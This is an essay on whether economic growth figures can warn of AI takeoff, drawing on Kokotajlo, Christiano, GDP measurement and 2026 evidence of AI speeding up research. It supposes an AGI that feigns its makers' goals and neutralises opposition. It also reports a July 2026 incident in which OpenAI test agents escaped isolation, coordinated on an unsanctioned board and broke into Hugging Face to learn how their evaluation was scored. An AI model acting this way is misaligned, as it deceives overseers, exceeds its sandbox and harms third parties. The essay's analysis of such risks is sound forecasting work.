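
Kokotajlo looks for a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They also dominated the oceans and held ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. In the year 1000 it was unclear whether any one region's people and culture would dominate the world, but by 1700 it was fairly clear that Europe's would, and others could do little to change that. Yet world output still seemed to be on the same trend as in antiquity. The industrial revolution is usually said to have begun in about 1760, and growth didn't really take off until around 1850.

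Christiano has said that slow takeoff would be like the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argues that if so, events as dramatic as the colonial conquests could happen before growth noticeably speeds up. He warns against relying heavily on the comparison, partly because it is unclear what would correspond to a failure of AI alignment.

When he posted the essay on the EA Forum, a commenter replied that Europe's growth was already extraordinary by 1700. The commenter used population estimates, which go back further than reliable figures for output.

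| Period | UK population growth per year | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

These rates are tiny by today's standards, but a population growing 0.14% a year doubles in about 500 years. If the world's population had grown that fast from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have increased about 4,000-fold, whereas typical estimates of the actual increase are closer to 50-fold.

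Kokotajlo answered with estimates that world output had grown by more than 0.14% a year in several earlier centuries. He had chosen 1700 because, in his data, it was the first time an observer could have said with confidence that something new was happening, and he thought the point of no return had already passed by then. The commenter replied that populations often grow quickly for a while, for instance when they recover from a disaster, but that fast growth over many centuries was unusual.

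The commenter then translated the story into modern terms. American output doubles in 15 years, roughly as fast as it ever has, and then doubles again in seven. Observers agree that growth has changed only at the end of the second doubling, several years after things started getting clearly crazy. The commenter wouldn't be surprised by such a scenario, and wasn't sure that the two of them disagreed. Kokotajlo concluded that the historical case was weaker evidence than he had thought for a gap between the point of no return and the acceleration of growth. He also agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, because growth will presumably speed up there first.

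The table still partly supports his original argument. Spain conquered more of the Americas than any other country, but its population grew only slightly faster between 1500 and 1700 than it had before. Britain's grew three times as fast as Spain's, so someone using growth figures to predict the leading conqueror would have picked the wrong country. The people of Mexico lost their independence in 1521, and they would have found nothing unusual in the world growth figures for the preceding centuries. European power showed in the growth figures only after many people had lost the chance to resist it.

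### Five substitutes for growth

If growth is a poor guide to the point of no return, it may also be a poor guide to whether takeoff is slow in the ways that matter. Kokotajlo tells two stories in which the pace of growth doesn't match the speed of takeoff.

In the first scenario, technologies take years to spread after someone demonstrates them. Weaker AI systems earn a lot of money, many developers compete, and smaller failures alarm everyone. Then somebody builds an AGI that only pretends to share its makers' goals. It neutralises its opposition before the older inventions have spread far enough to raise growth. Research speeds up soon afterwards, and economic growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between. By Christiano's definition this is a fast takeoff, even though people had years of warning.

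In the second story, a government and a leading technology company take over the country's major computing centres and build a human-level AGI. It costs $10,000 per hour of thought and is bad at handling objects, but it is good at science and at predicting people. It soon neutralises its opposition. Because the AGI is expensive and overcoming the restrictions on it takes time, output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, although the point of no return passes with very little warning.

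The stories show that the definition can give the wrong answer, but they don't show how often it would. Kokotajlo himself thinks that growth is probably correlated with the things he cares about, though not very strongly. He proposes looking at those things directly, in the period before the first major point of no return:

- **Warning shots:** smaller AI failures happen before the catastrophic ones, and people can learn from them.
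- **Variety of systems:** the most important AIs differ from each other and aren't all adjusted copies of one model.
- **Awareness of risk:** many more people are seriously worried about AI.
- **Number of leading actors:** many projects are making progress, not just a few.
- **Strangeness of the times:** important things are happening fast, and new technology has changed the strategic situation.

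The more these conditions hold, the slower the takeoff in Kokotajlo's sense. This definition is much less precise than one based on doubling times, but he prefers it because he thinks doubling times measure the wrong thing. It also lets people ask whether some conditions might hold without the others. For example, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 could count as a warning shot regardless of what was happening to world output.

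However, a higher score isn't always safer. If many projects are close to the frontier, no single one can easily take over, but they will also find it harder to agree on a pause. A variety of systems makes a shared flaw less likely, but it also makes it more likely that at least one system has a dangerous flaw. Strange times may make officials willing to consider drastic measures, or leave them too busy to consider any. A strategist would therefore learn more from the five separately than from a total. For example, someone working on a treaty needs warning shots and widespread concern, while a company that hopes to use a lead needs few rivals.

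Nobody can be sure when the period Kokotajlo cares about has begun, because that depends on a point of no return that may still lie ahead. But people can observe the five conditions at any time, even before AI spreads through the economy. Kokotajlo thinks the market value of the leading AI projects is a significantly better numerical indicator than world output. Investors can react to a new ability as soon as they learn of it, years before it raises output. But they can be wrong about what it will earn, and an AI project that a government keeps secret may have no market value.

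## What GDP leaves out

Kokotajlo argues that growth may accelerate too late to serve as a warning. Measured growth might also stay modest while AI is already transforming production, because of how statisticians combine millions of prices and quantities into one figure.

### From many prices to one figure

Statisticians add up different goods by multiplying the quantity of each by its price. To calculate real GDP growth, they use the same prices for both years, and the result depends on which prices they choose. Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, imagines an economy that produces three units of apples and three of brass, at $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units of brass and the same three units of apples. Output triples at the old prices, from $6 to $18, but rises only 36% at the new prices, from $3.30 to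 $4.50.

The United States stopped relying on a single base year in 1996, and most other rich countries have done the same. Their statisticians compare each year with the one before and multiply the results together, a method called chain-weighting. For the change in brass production, the American formula takes the geometric mean of the two answers, so output rises 2.02-fold. When quantities change gradually, growth is roughly

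*g* = *s*<sub>1</sub>*g*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>*g*<sub>2</sub> + …,

where *g*<sub>1</sub> is the growth in the quantity of the first good, *s*<sub>1</sub> is its share of all spending, and so on. The economist Phil Trammell gives an example in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026): if a good accounts for 20% of spending, a 1% rise in its quantity adds 0.2% to the total. If the good later becomes so cheap that it accounts for only 1% of spending, the same rise adds 0.01%.

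### Half of the basket

Suppose people consume two goods in fixed proportion, and each makes up half the cost of a $1 basket. If AI makes one of them 10 times cheaper, the basket costs 55 cents, so the same resources produce 1/0.55 = 1.82 times as many baskets. Making that good another 1,000 times cheaper lowers the basket's cost only to just over 50 cents, which raises output by another 10%, to about twice its original level.

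Fixed proportions are an extreme case. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how readily people switch to whichever good has become cheaper. If *σ* is 0.5, when the price of one good falls by 1% relative to another, people buy about 0.5% more of it relative to the other.

| How readily people switch | Output if half the basket is 10 times cheaper | Output if it is 10,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
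| Not at all (*σ* = 0) | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| Reluctantly (*σ* = 0.5) | 2.31 | 3.92 |
| They always spend half on each good (*σ* = 1) | 3.16 | 100 |
| Eagerly (*σ* = 2) | 5.5 | 5,000 |

When *σ* is below 1, people spend a growing share of their money on the good that hasn't improved, which caps output. This is called Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol. A string quartet needs as many musicians as it did two centuries ago, but their pay has to keep up with pay in industries where each worker produces far more, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

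Wentworth concludes that real GDP growth mostly tracks the goods that technology has revolutionised least. American output has grown only about sixfold since 1960, although the electronics on Wentworth's desk would have cost hundreds of times an average income then, if anyone could have made them. Wentworth expects the growth curve to look smooth even after a massive jump in AI, because statisticians would calculate it using prices from after the jump, and some goods, such as paintings by the old masters, would not have become cheaper. If so, the smoothness of past growth is no reason to expect smooth progress in AI.

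This goes too far for countries that use chain-weighting. Wentworth acknowledges that with this method, dramatic progress in one industry does raise growth for a few years, until its prices have fallen far enough. Those are the years when a warning would be useful. The low weight on cheap goods can also be correct. A commenter on Wentworth's essay gives the example of wine made in 2058, which is infinitely expensive until that year, when its price collapses without this being a revolution. If people badly want more of a good as it gets cheaper, they keep spending money on it and it keeps its weight in GDP.

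### Benefits without a price

GDP leaves out some benefits because nobody pays for them. It includes the cooking in a restaurant meal, but only the ingredients in a meal a family cooks at home. New software is often free from the day it's released, so GDP can miss its benefits to users too. A project called GDP-B tries to fill this gap by asking people how much money they would accept to give up such products.

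Another commenter on the essay imagines a pill that gives people 30 more years of good health. The pill would add a lot to measured output if it started out very expensive and got cheaper over time. If it were very cheap from the start, it would add little and put much of the health care industry out of business, so GDP might even fall. Free medical advice from an AI could have the same effect on a smaller scale.

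Research that a company uses but doesn't sell is harder to value. Statisticians count it as investment, but without a sale price they usually value it at what it cost. If AI lets a laboratory make ten discoveries on the budget that used to produce one, its measured research stays about the same until the discoveries improve something people buy. A company whose AI is good at improving AI might well prefer to keep it for its own research, so the gap between actual and measured research could be largest just as takeoff begins.

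Measured output can also dip when firms adopt a new technology. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 90, because statisticians don't count the better organisation that the ten have created. When they return to their old jobs and the firm produces 130 units, growth looks faster than it is, because the firm is now benefiting from an investment that nobody recorded. Productivity growth can therefore be weak early in an AI boom even if a large change is under way. It would also be weak if AI were not much use, so anyone who appeals to the J-curve should say when they expect the upturn.

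Narrower statistics can sometimes show what GDP misses. For example, a count of typists would have shown that computers were replacing them. A reply to *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* suggests that people who complain that GDP didn't show this should ask what measure would have.

### Weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI by treating production as a set of tasks. However good AI becomes at some tasks, the ones it can't do limit total output. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), this is why they emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

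Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the total "weak links". In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), they calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share *s* of spending, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))<sup>*σ* / (1 − *σ*)</sup>.

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so automating it perfectly would raise output by only 2% if the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, is 0.5. Automating all cognitive work, estimated at a third of GDP, would add less than 20% if *σ* is 0.3.

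"Nothing else changed" is a strong assumption, because the people who used to do the automated work could do something else. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu let all the freed workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies output by a further 1/(1 − *s*). In the two-goods example, the whole doubling comes from moving resources this way.

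| Share of tasks that AI does without limit | *σ* | Output if nobody moves | Output if freed resources move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 33% | 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 10 | 100 |

A 100-fold increase would produce explosive growth unless it took much longer than a decade. Erdil and Besiroglu think *σ* would have to be below about a third to prevent gains that large, and they cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87. But those estimates describe substitution between labour and capital as a whole, and individual tasks may be harder to substitute for one another. The calculation also assumes almost unlimited AI labour. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

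Weak links may hold back prosperity more than they hold back danger. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that they "may actually speed up the risks", because damaging one link can break the whole chain. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. This supports Kokotajlo's view that the dangerous abilities may not be the ones that raise growth. But AI research has weak links too. If it still depends on people for some tasks, those tasks will limit how fast AI can improve itself, and superintelligence may take longer to arrive.

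### Why the forecasts differ

Daron Acemoglu's forecast is among the lowest. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he multiplies the fraction of tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving per task. MIT Sloan reports that he expects AI to do only about 5% of tasks profitably within ten years. If it cut the cost of those tasks by 13%, productivity would rise by 0.65% over the decade, close to his upper estimate of 0.66%. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his figures and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much.

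Both estimates are about AI that does a limited set of tasks more cheaply. Jones and Tonetti also let automation speed up research, which leads to better machines and more automation. By their estimate, if American firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, the private sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then. Machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs, so most of the gain came from handing more tasks to machines. These figures depend on asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

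Jones and Tonetti then project two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

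Erdil and Besiroglu consider AI that can widely replace human workers. They calculate that output could grow by more than 30% a year, even without any new technology, if the economy saved a fifth of its income and a digital worker as productive as the average American cost no more than about $15,000 to create. They arrived at roughly that cost by estimating how much computation a human brain performs. A higher published estimate of the brain's computation would make the digital worker ten times as expensive, which would have made explosive growth look unlikely at 2023 prices. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

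The research group Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025), a model in which investment pays for computing power and research. These let AI do more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest. Users can choose their own assumptions about how well AI's work substitutes for people's, how costly it is to expand production quickly, and how much computation full automation requires. *GATE* assumes that full automation is eventually possible and that a planner invests in whatever is best for consumers over the long run. Real companies would probably invest less because they capture only part of the benefit of their research, though users can adjust for this.

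| Forecast | What AI automates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 5% of tasks in ten years | Productivity up by at most 0.66% in total |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | More tasks each year, at the private sector's past pace | 2.5% growth by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | The same, at the computer industry's pace | Nearly 10% growth by 2040 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Most or all tasks | About even odds of 30% growth this century |
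| *GATE* | All tasks, given enough computation | Depends on the user's settings |

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between the two camps largely to weak links. But Jones and Tonetti's two projections use the same *σ* of 0.3 and differ only in how fast machines improve, which is enough to raise growth in 2040 from little more than 2% to nearly 10%. Weak links make the last few tasks extremely important, but they don't determine when AI will be able to do them. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30% growth by 2040, mainly because he expects automation to happen sooner than Jones does. In a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth can also explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

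Growth figures may take a long time to settle the argument. In Jones and Tonetti's slower projection, growth eventually explodes if AI can do every task but falls to about 0.5% a year if 3% of tasks always need people. The two paths look the same for the next 75 years.

### New goods after full automation

Most economists who expect bottlenecks have in mind tasks that only people can do. If machines could do everything, including building more machines, Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that growth would rise dramatically in nearly all standard models. Trammell has since argued that even this may not raise measured growth for good. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025) gives an example with two goods:

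1. At first only the first good exists, and people produce 2% more of it each year.
2. Then machines take over all production and also make a second good possible. For 14 years, productivity rises by 30% a year for both. People already have enough of the first good, so they put all the new capacity into the second, and end up with 66 units of it for every unit of the first.
3. After that, production of the first good doubles every year, but production of the second stops growing. The first good accounts for only 1/67 of spending, so GDP grows by 100%/67, or 1.5% a year.

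Everyone is much better off than before, but growth is slower. If nobody had invented the second good, GDP would be doubling every year. Unlike in the usual version of Baumol's argument, no task here needs a human.

Jess Riedel replied that this is still basically Baumol's effect, and that it comes from what people want, not from automation. Riedel thinks AI is no more likely than earlier technologies to reveal such a quirk in people's wants, and expects advanced AI to bring rapid growth as long as some people have unlimited ambitions, such as exploring the Andromeda galaxy. Trammell replied that automation and new goods would probably arrive together, since the same advances make both possible, but doesn't consider the argument a very strong reason to expect slow growth.

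In this example, people would still get a clear warning, because growth runs at 30% a year for 14 years before it slows down. To hide the transformation entirely, slow-growing new goods would have to attract most of people's spending from the start.

In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell also gives the case for extremely fast growth. If each robot can build *A* robots a year and the economy invests a fraction *s* of its output, the number of robots grows at a rate of *sA*. If *A* is 1 and *s* is 20%, the growth rate is 20% a year, but *A* could be far higher. An octopus can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and Trammell sees no reason to think biology has reached the limit.

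Trammell nevertheless gives a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or human company, permanently limits growth before it has risen more than tenfold. If that doesn't happen and machines automate everything, Trammell still gives a one in four chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate. Together, these estimates imply about an even chance that growth exceeds ten times today's rate, or around 30% a year. Even growth at Trammell's middle estimate would therefore be impossible to overlook.

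### What would still show

The best defence of growth figures is that a large enough change in physical production would show up in them despite these gaps. Factories, power stations and robots count as investment even if consumers never use what they make. An industry that accounts for 5% of spending and doubles its output in a year adds about five percentage points to growth.

An industry whose output doubles every year can remain a small share of spending only if its prices roughly halve every year. Even transistor prices haven't fallen that fast. Wentworth's rough figure of a trillion-fold drop since 1960 works out to a fall of about 36% a year. Steel, concrete and electricity are unlikely to get cheaper any faster, because producing them takes land, fuel and heavy equipment.

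The ceiling in the two-goods example is less of a problem from this point of view. A doubling of output within a few years would alarm any government, whether the cause was a 10-fold or a 10,000-fold improvement in half of production. Officials couldn't tell which from the output figures and would need more direct measures. Riedel and Trammell both suggest tracking energy use, which doesn't depend on prices or on what people want to buy.

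None of this helps much in Kokotajlo's scenarios where an AI gains power before it has transformed the economy.

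## What growth figures and direct measures of AI progress have shown

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). This is fast for a rich country, but at that rate output would take more than 16 years to double. The growth figures did not show how quickly AI was progressing. In November, the month the bureau published its estimate, outside investigators estimated that a leading AI company was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was doing more of the research.

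### An investment boom and ordinary growth

BEA reports quarterly growth as an annual rate, which is how much output would grow in a year if the quarter's pace continued. The third quarter's 4.3% rate therefore means that output rose by about 1.1% from the second quarter. Growth also varies widely from quarter to quarter. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth, so 4.3% is barely outside the recent range. Four weeks earlier, BEA had put third-quarter growth at 3.4%. The 0.9-point revision is larger than the 0.7 points a year that Aghion and Bunel expect AI to add to productivity growth, so an effect of that size could easily go unnoticed for a while.

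AI investment clearly contributed to growth. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate, business investment rose at a 12.7% annual rate, with software up 9.6% and information processing equipment up 37.4%. These rates overstate AI's contribution to American output, because companies import many of the chips. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on foreign chips, investment rises by $10 billion but GDP by only $4 billion. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) notes that a surge in such imports weighed on growth, and that data centres crowded out home building, which fell by 3.3%. The economy was not relying on AI alone, since consumer spending grew by 3.8%.

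Investment figures also measure what companies spend on building AI rather than what people gain from using it. A boom in data centres would look much the same in these figures whether the AI transformed the economy or proved disappointing.

World economic growth is between 3% and 4% a year and shows no acceleration. This is far below Kokotajlo's threshold of 9% and the 19% needed for the economy to double in four years.

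### Jobs, adoption and revenue

US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026 and unemployment was 4.0%, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Goldman Sachs also estimates that data centres have raised construction employment 319,000 above its trend. The layoff count excludes people companies never hired because AI could do the work, and it may include layoffs that would have happened anyway.

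The same article cites Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. This is some evidence against the view that AI is transforming business, but the question doesn't distinguish a company that saved 0.1% from one that doubled its profit, so the effect could grow a great deal among the 37% without changing the share.

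AI companies' own revenue has grown much faster. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by April 2026 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts the company's total third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

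This is roughly a 12-fold rise in a year. Growth over the previous quarter had slowed to 47%, which still compounds to 4.7-fold a year. In Christiano's simple model, if AI substitutes for people, takeoff is fast when AI's output grows more than about threefold a year. If AI and people complement each other, the threshold is about 5.6-fold in the version worked out earlier. So Anthropic's latest pace is consistent with fast or slow takeoff, depending on how much AI and people complement each other. One company's revenue is a poor measure of AI's total output, since the company may be taking customers from rivals, and customers may gain more than they pay.

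Anthropic's sales of $17 billion a quarter are still less than 0.1% of world output. An industry this small can grow very fast for a year or two before it noticeably changes the total.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) in September and a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. According to the November figures in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate at which OpenAI's coding agents completed tasks without human help rose between March and October. It went from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

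These are real tasks that researchers gave to agents, so they are more relevant than most benchmarks, but they are also harder to interpret. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so the success rate can rise as they learn what agents are good at, even if the agents don't improve. The success rate can also understate progress if researchers give better agents harder work.

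Success rates on individual tasks varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users. If a project needed one task of each kind and the outcomes were independent, agents would finish both unaided about 20% of the time. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to become the bottlenecks. In September it said that people still set research priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents produced.

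Use of the agents has risen faster than their success rate. Until June 2026, agents at OpenAI worked fewer total hours than its researchers. By mid-August, they worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. But this measures effort, so an agent that spends a day on a failed experiment counts as much as one that makes a discovery.

### Whether AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic

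METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It used an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from models' scores on many tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main result as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

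Outsiders can't check most of this. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the public version omits most of the evidence that METR's investigators found most informative, including their reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Anthropic has an interest in appearing advanced, but the result also bears on a threshold for dramatic acceleration in its own safety policy, so it was not purely flattering. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

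Cotra estimates how much more work AI must be doing for overall progress to double:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve about two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power doesn't change, the amount of work has to rise by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times.
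3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the increase may have to be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain, which fits. But the calculation attributes the whole doubling to AI, and Anthropic has probably also given its researchers more computers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, assumes that software progress is proportional to

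*L*<sup>0.55</sup> × *C*<sup>0.45</sup>,

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is computing power for research. To make software progress 2.5 times as fast with the same computing power, labour has to rise 5.3-fold. If computing power doubles, a threefold rise is enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI directly caused less than half of the acceleration, and that limiting computing power for research would therefore be a more effective regulation than METR's figure suggests.

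Both explanations are bad news for anyone who wants more time, but they imply different futures, because a company can copy its AI more easily than it can keep doubling its computers. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the result as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is near, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. Davidson argues that a doubling without an obvious shortage of computing power rules out the strongest versions of the economists' case for bottlenecks. Weaker versions, in which experiments become the bottleneck a little later, are still plausible.

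### A steep fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token, or small piece of text, in an enormous collection of documents. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gave probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on to the *n* tokens that actually came next, the loss is

*L* = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*n*</sub>) / *n*.

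Perplexity is *e*<sup>*L*</sup>. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onward, measured on OpenAI's own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, leaving out a model that OpenAI has only used internally. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. With natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

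The seven-fold figure is so high largely because the earlier period was slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss despite being almost three years apart. During those years OpenAI made its models far more capable in other ways, above all through reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are on Epoch's scale, where the best models have gained 16.6 points a year, o3 was about 16 months of normal progress ahead of GPT-4o.

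The acceleration may also be partly due to timing. A post in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and released the accumulated improvements at once. If so, the steep line would flatten once OpenAI had caught up, and the acceleration could have happened without AI doing much of the research. This is a serious alternative, and data from a few more models should help to settle it. Another worry is that OpenAI tested its models on code, which recent models see more of in training. However, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) compared models that anyone can download and found that testing them on code or on web text made little difference.

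Other measures show acceleration at other times. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's measurement at Anthropic puts the doubling after October 2025, while the trend in OpenAI's loss changed in February 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for why the trend in the capability indexes didn't change along with the loss, which is that models may differ in how much they gain from producing more text while they work. The direct measures all show AI improving faster than it was in 2023, but they differ on when it sped up and by how much.

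Measurement is also getting harder, as METR's researchers found when they tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### Forecasts that moved with the evidence

Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, combines such measures into forecasts. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, AI went from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised the estimate to about 75%.

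The forecast dates nevertheless moved earlier during the year. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added AI companies' revenue and the speedup of their programmers to the evidence, but the forecast changed little. METR then reported on Anthropic, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that if METR was right, AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

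The forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

Changing a forecast this much because of one report is reasonable if the report measures what matters most, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on that report. If computing power explains most of Anthropic's speedup, as Tadepalli argues, much of the reason for the change disappears. The forecasters' agreement adds little to METR's evidence, because they all rely on the same estimate.

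### The July break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of a large group of agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, not to steal the answers.

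On July 20, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research systems, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks it paused RL on the latest models it intended to release, then resumed some of the work under stricter controls. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", which seems right because nobody intended the failure, many agents acted together, and people survived to study it. OpenAI tightened its monitoring, and Amodei used the incident to argue for a slower pace. It is unclear whether the industry has learned enough, since the pause was short and covered only part of one company's work.

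Nothing in the growth figures pointed to the break-in. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) reports that the economy grew at a rate of 2.2% in the preceding quarter. BEA published its first estimate for the quarter that included July on October 29, more than three months after the break-in. That estimate could not have recorded the incident anyway, because the agents were in a test and their work was not for sale.

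### What each side would have expected

| View | What it would lead people to expect | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: growth usually speeds up before the most dangerous AI | Fast growth in AI-related industries, then in total output | AI investment boomed, but total growth stayed ordinary |
| Yudkowsky: growth stays near its trend until very late | Ordinary growth, even as AI becomes dangerous | Growth was ordinary |
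| Kokotajlo: growth may speed up too late to be a warning | Other signs of danger while growth is below 9% | AI research sped up and agents attacked a company at 2–4% growth |
| Economists who expect weak links | Great improvement at some tasks, with little effect on output | This fits output, but AI research sped up despite its own weak links |

Ordinary growth can't settle the matter by itself, because Christiano would also have expected it in 2026 if AGI was still far away.

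As Kokotajlo pointed out in 2021, if Christiano is right and AGI arrives in 2030, world output should double between 2025 and 2028. Given the IMF's growth figures of 3.5% for 2025 and 3.1% for 2026, output would have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028 to double on time. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date would leave even less time. Either AGI is further away than these forecasters think, or it will arrive without the four-year doubling that Christiano's definition requires. Direct measures of AI progress make the second possibility more likely than it looked in 2021, which favours Kokotajlo's view.

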